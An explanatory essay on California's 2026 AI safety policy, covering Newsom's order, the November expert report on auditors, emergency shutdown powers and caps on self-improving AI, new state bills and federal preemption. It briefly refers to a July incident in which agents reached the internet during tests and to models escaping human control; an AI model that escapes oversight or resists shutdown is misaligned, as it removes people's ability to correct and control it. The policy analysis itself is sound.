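On 18 September Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend stronger rules within two months. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that Newsom wanted proposals for outside evaluators at AI companies, independent checks of the frameworks that SB 53 requires, and a wider duty to report incidents in which a company loses control of a model. Newsom also asked how to require a "kill switch", an idea from the bill he had vetoed in 2024.

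Neither candidate to succeed him would commit to these ideas at the time, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). After winning the election, Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

The agencies published their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Four people advised them, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Alondra Nelson led the White House science office under President Biden, and Rob Reich is a Stanford professor who advised the US AI Safety Institute. Gillian Hadfield studies legal and regulatory systems for AI at Johns Hopkins, and Jason Goldman was an early product leader at Google and Twitter before becoming the first White House chief digital officer.

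The table compares their main recommendations with the vetoed bill and the current law. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes the recommendations in more detail.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 | The November 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Reasonable measures against critical harm | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets baseline standards |
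| Outside checks | Annual audits | None required | Independent testing during training, development and use |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down a model | No requirement | Developers must prove that they can, and the state can order it in an emergency |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 48 hours for critical safety incidents |
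| Whistleblowers | Employees can report violations to the state | Mainly safety staff | Add contractors and former employees |

The report is as strict as the bill Newsom vetoed on most of these subjects, and stricter on some. Its baseline standards would apply to all AI developers, so the objection about the burden on small companies, which was weak against SB 53, is stronger here. The cost to a startup would depend on what the standards require, and the state has not written them.

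#### Who chooses the auditor

A company that pays its own auditor can replace it. Rif Saurous of METR, the non-profit that tests frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies to get more work. The report recommends that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those that are not independent or expert enough. It also suggests that state officials could assign auditors to companies, which would deal with the pressure more directly than licensing. Illinois lets developers choose their own auditors.

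#### Ordering a shutdown

State officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Like SB 1047's shutdown rule, this power would have done little during the July attack, which OpenAI noticed too late. It would be more useful after an early warning. If the state had learned in May that agents were reaching the internet, it could have pressed OpenAI to stop the tests and ordered a shutdown if OpenAI refused.

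A shutdown power therefore relies on good reporting. It also has a technical limit, since nobody can switch off a model whose weights people have already downloaded to their own computers.

#### Capping self-improvement

The report's newest idea concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human help. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state would gain the power to cap this work. Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised the report for including a ban, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But the state could use this power only once automated research creates a material risk of catastrophe, and the report does "not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately."

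AI Special Session's campaign page *Newsom* quotes that sentence, but the campaigners disagree with it. They want a cap immediately because they fear that clear evidence of danger would come too late. The state's experts faced the same dilemma in 2025 and reached the opposite conclusion. Waiting is easier to defend if officials can see the danger approaching, and the proposed disclosures would give them one figure to watch, computing power. However, this is only a rough guide to how much of its own research an AI system is doing, and a company could make rapid progress with relatively little computing power.

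Speaking for Anthropic, its chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, said the report had moved the discussion of independent evaluation forward. He had helped lead Newsom's 2025 expert group before taking that post. Reich said the cafeteria at a frontier developer faces more oversight than the models do. Stuart Russell had made nearly the same comparison with sandwich shops a year earlier, when he was supporting SB 53.

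### The bills of 7 December

Legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on the first day of the new session, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). Some would place state evaluators inside large AI companies or make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control. Wiener had reassured his colleagues in 2025 that SB 53 was not a liability bill. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) described another package, with emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

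Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would make disclosure part of a stricter system. Large developers would publish monthly figures on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. The bill would also limit the computing power a company can use to build more capable systems. Cal OES could restrict the release of frontier models and make companies do more research on their risks, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

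Those are large responsibilities for Cal OES. In August it was still writing procedures for handling incident reports, and setting limits on computing power would require much more technical knowledge.

Attorney General Rob Bonta, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsor the bill, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Encode also sponsored SB 53. A limit on computing power will test the 2025 coalition harder than SB 813 did, because supporters have to agree that slowing AI is justified. Someone who wants companies to explain themselves has no particular reason to want less powerful models, so a union or children's charity could reasonably support SB 53 and stay out of this bill.

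### Federal rules and the threat to state laws

The Trump administration has been trying to stop states from regulating AI on their own, but Congress has not agreed on a national law to replace state laws. The Senate ended one attempt to block state regulation by a 99–1 vote in July 2025. In early December 2026, White said Congress still seemed unable to compromise. SB 53 therefore remains in force, and Bonta's office says it is monitoring whether companies comply.

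OpenAI favours what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that later become a national standard. A blueprint that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed in June would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then bar states from making their own rules, so California could not add a shutdown power if Congress had left it out.

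The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, shows that a federal law could also be stronger than SB 53. Twice a year, an auditor licensed by a federal centre would check whether each large developer had complied. The auditor would also judge whether the developer's framework was adequate, which goes further than the Illinois audit. The centre could refer problems to the US Attorney General. Newsom asked Congress to adopt California's recommendations or treat them as "a floor, not a ceiling". With a floor, a national law could raise standards everywhere and states could still go further.

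The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who had recently dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy". Reuters reported in early December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

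Both deadlines were still ahead in the second week of December. If the companies meet them, the Accord could produce outside audits sooner than any California law. But the companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first auditors may have little to measure them against. Companies also face no penalty for breaking a voluntary promise, although falsely claiming in public to have kept it could violate consumer protection law.

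### Whether disclosure helped or delayed stronger rules

The best defence of SB 53 as "a critical first step" comes from *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer, Scott Singer, also worked on California's 2025 expert report. It says more steps should follow, and repeats the 2025 argument that the evidence the law produces can lead to better rules. Singer and the other contributors want California to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure the government hears about serious incidents, and prepare for self-improving AI.

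The Illinois example supports this defence. The state's legislators started with SB 53's framework and added an auditor before the Hugging Face attack created a sense of emergency. Several of the proposed powers also depend on disclosure, because an auditor needs a written commitment to check, and officials cannot order a shutdown if nobody tells them something has gone wrong.

The defence is weaker on evidence. The information that most changed the debate in 2026 came from Hugging Face's notice, the companies' voluntary accounts and outside researchers. SB 53 was supposed to bring such facts to light, but state officials decided it did not apply to the year's most important incident. Californians learned from the episode mainly that the law's reporting rule was too narrow, which is useful evidence for the next law but took a major incident to discover.

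Critics can argue that California lost two years, because Newsom vetoed annual audits and a shutdown requirement in September 2024, then promoted a report recommending both in November 2026. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators had weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who now leads an institute for verifying AI, wrote that AI companies cannot object to an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails". He added that some of those now asking for regulation had recently tried to overturn most state AI laws.

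California did not have enough qualified auditors, which is the usual excuse for the delay, but a profession rarely develops before anyone has to hire its members. If SB 1047 had become law, companies would have needed auditors and the state would have had to set standards for them. The audits would have begun only in 2026, and the early ones might have been poor, but legislators would have had a few months of experience to draw on when they finished SB 813.

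The veto delayed stricter rules more than the later cuts to SB 53 did. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits only from 2030, so legislators could still pass an audit requirement in 2027 that takes effect sooner. The governor had already blocked stricter rules in California, so the disclosure law did not block them in 2025, and the realistic alternative to it that year was probably no law.

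New York is a better example of disclosure replacing something stronger. Its legislature had passed a ban on releasing unsafe models, and Governor Hochul used SB 53's text to remove the ban. Once California had a weaker law, companies and governors elsewhere could point to it as the reasonable option. A federal law that copied SB 53 and overrode state laws would likewise replace stronger rules with disclosure across the country.
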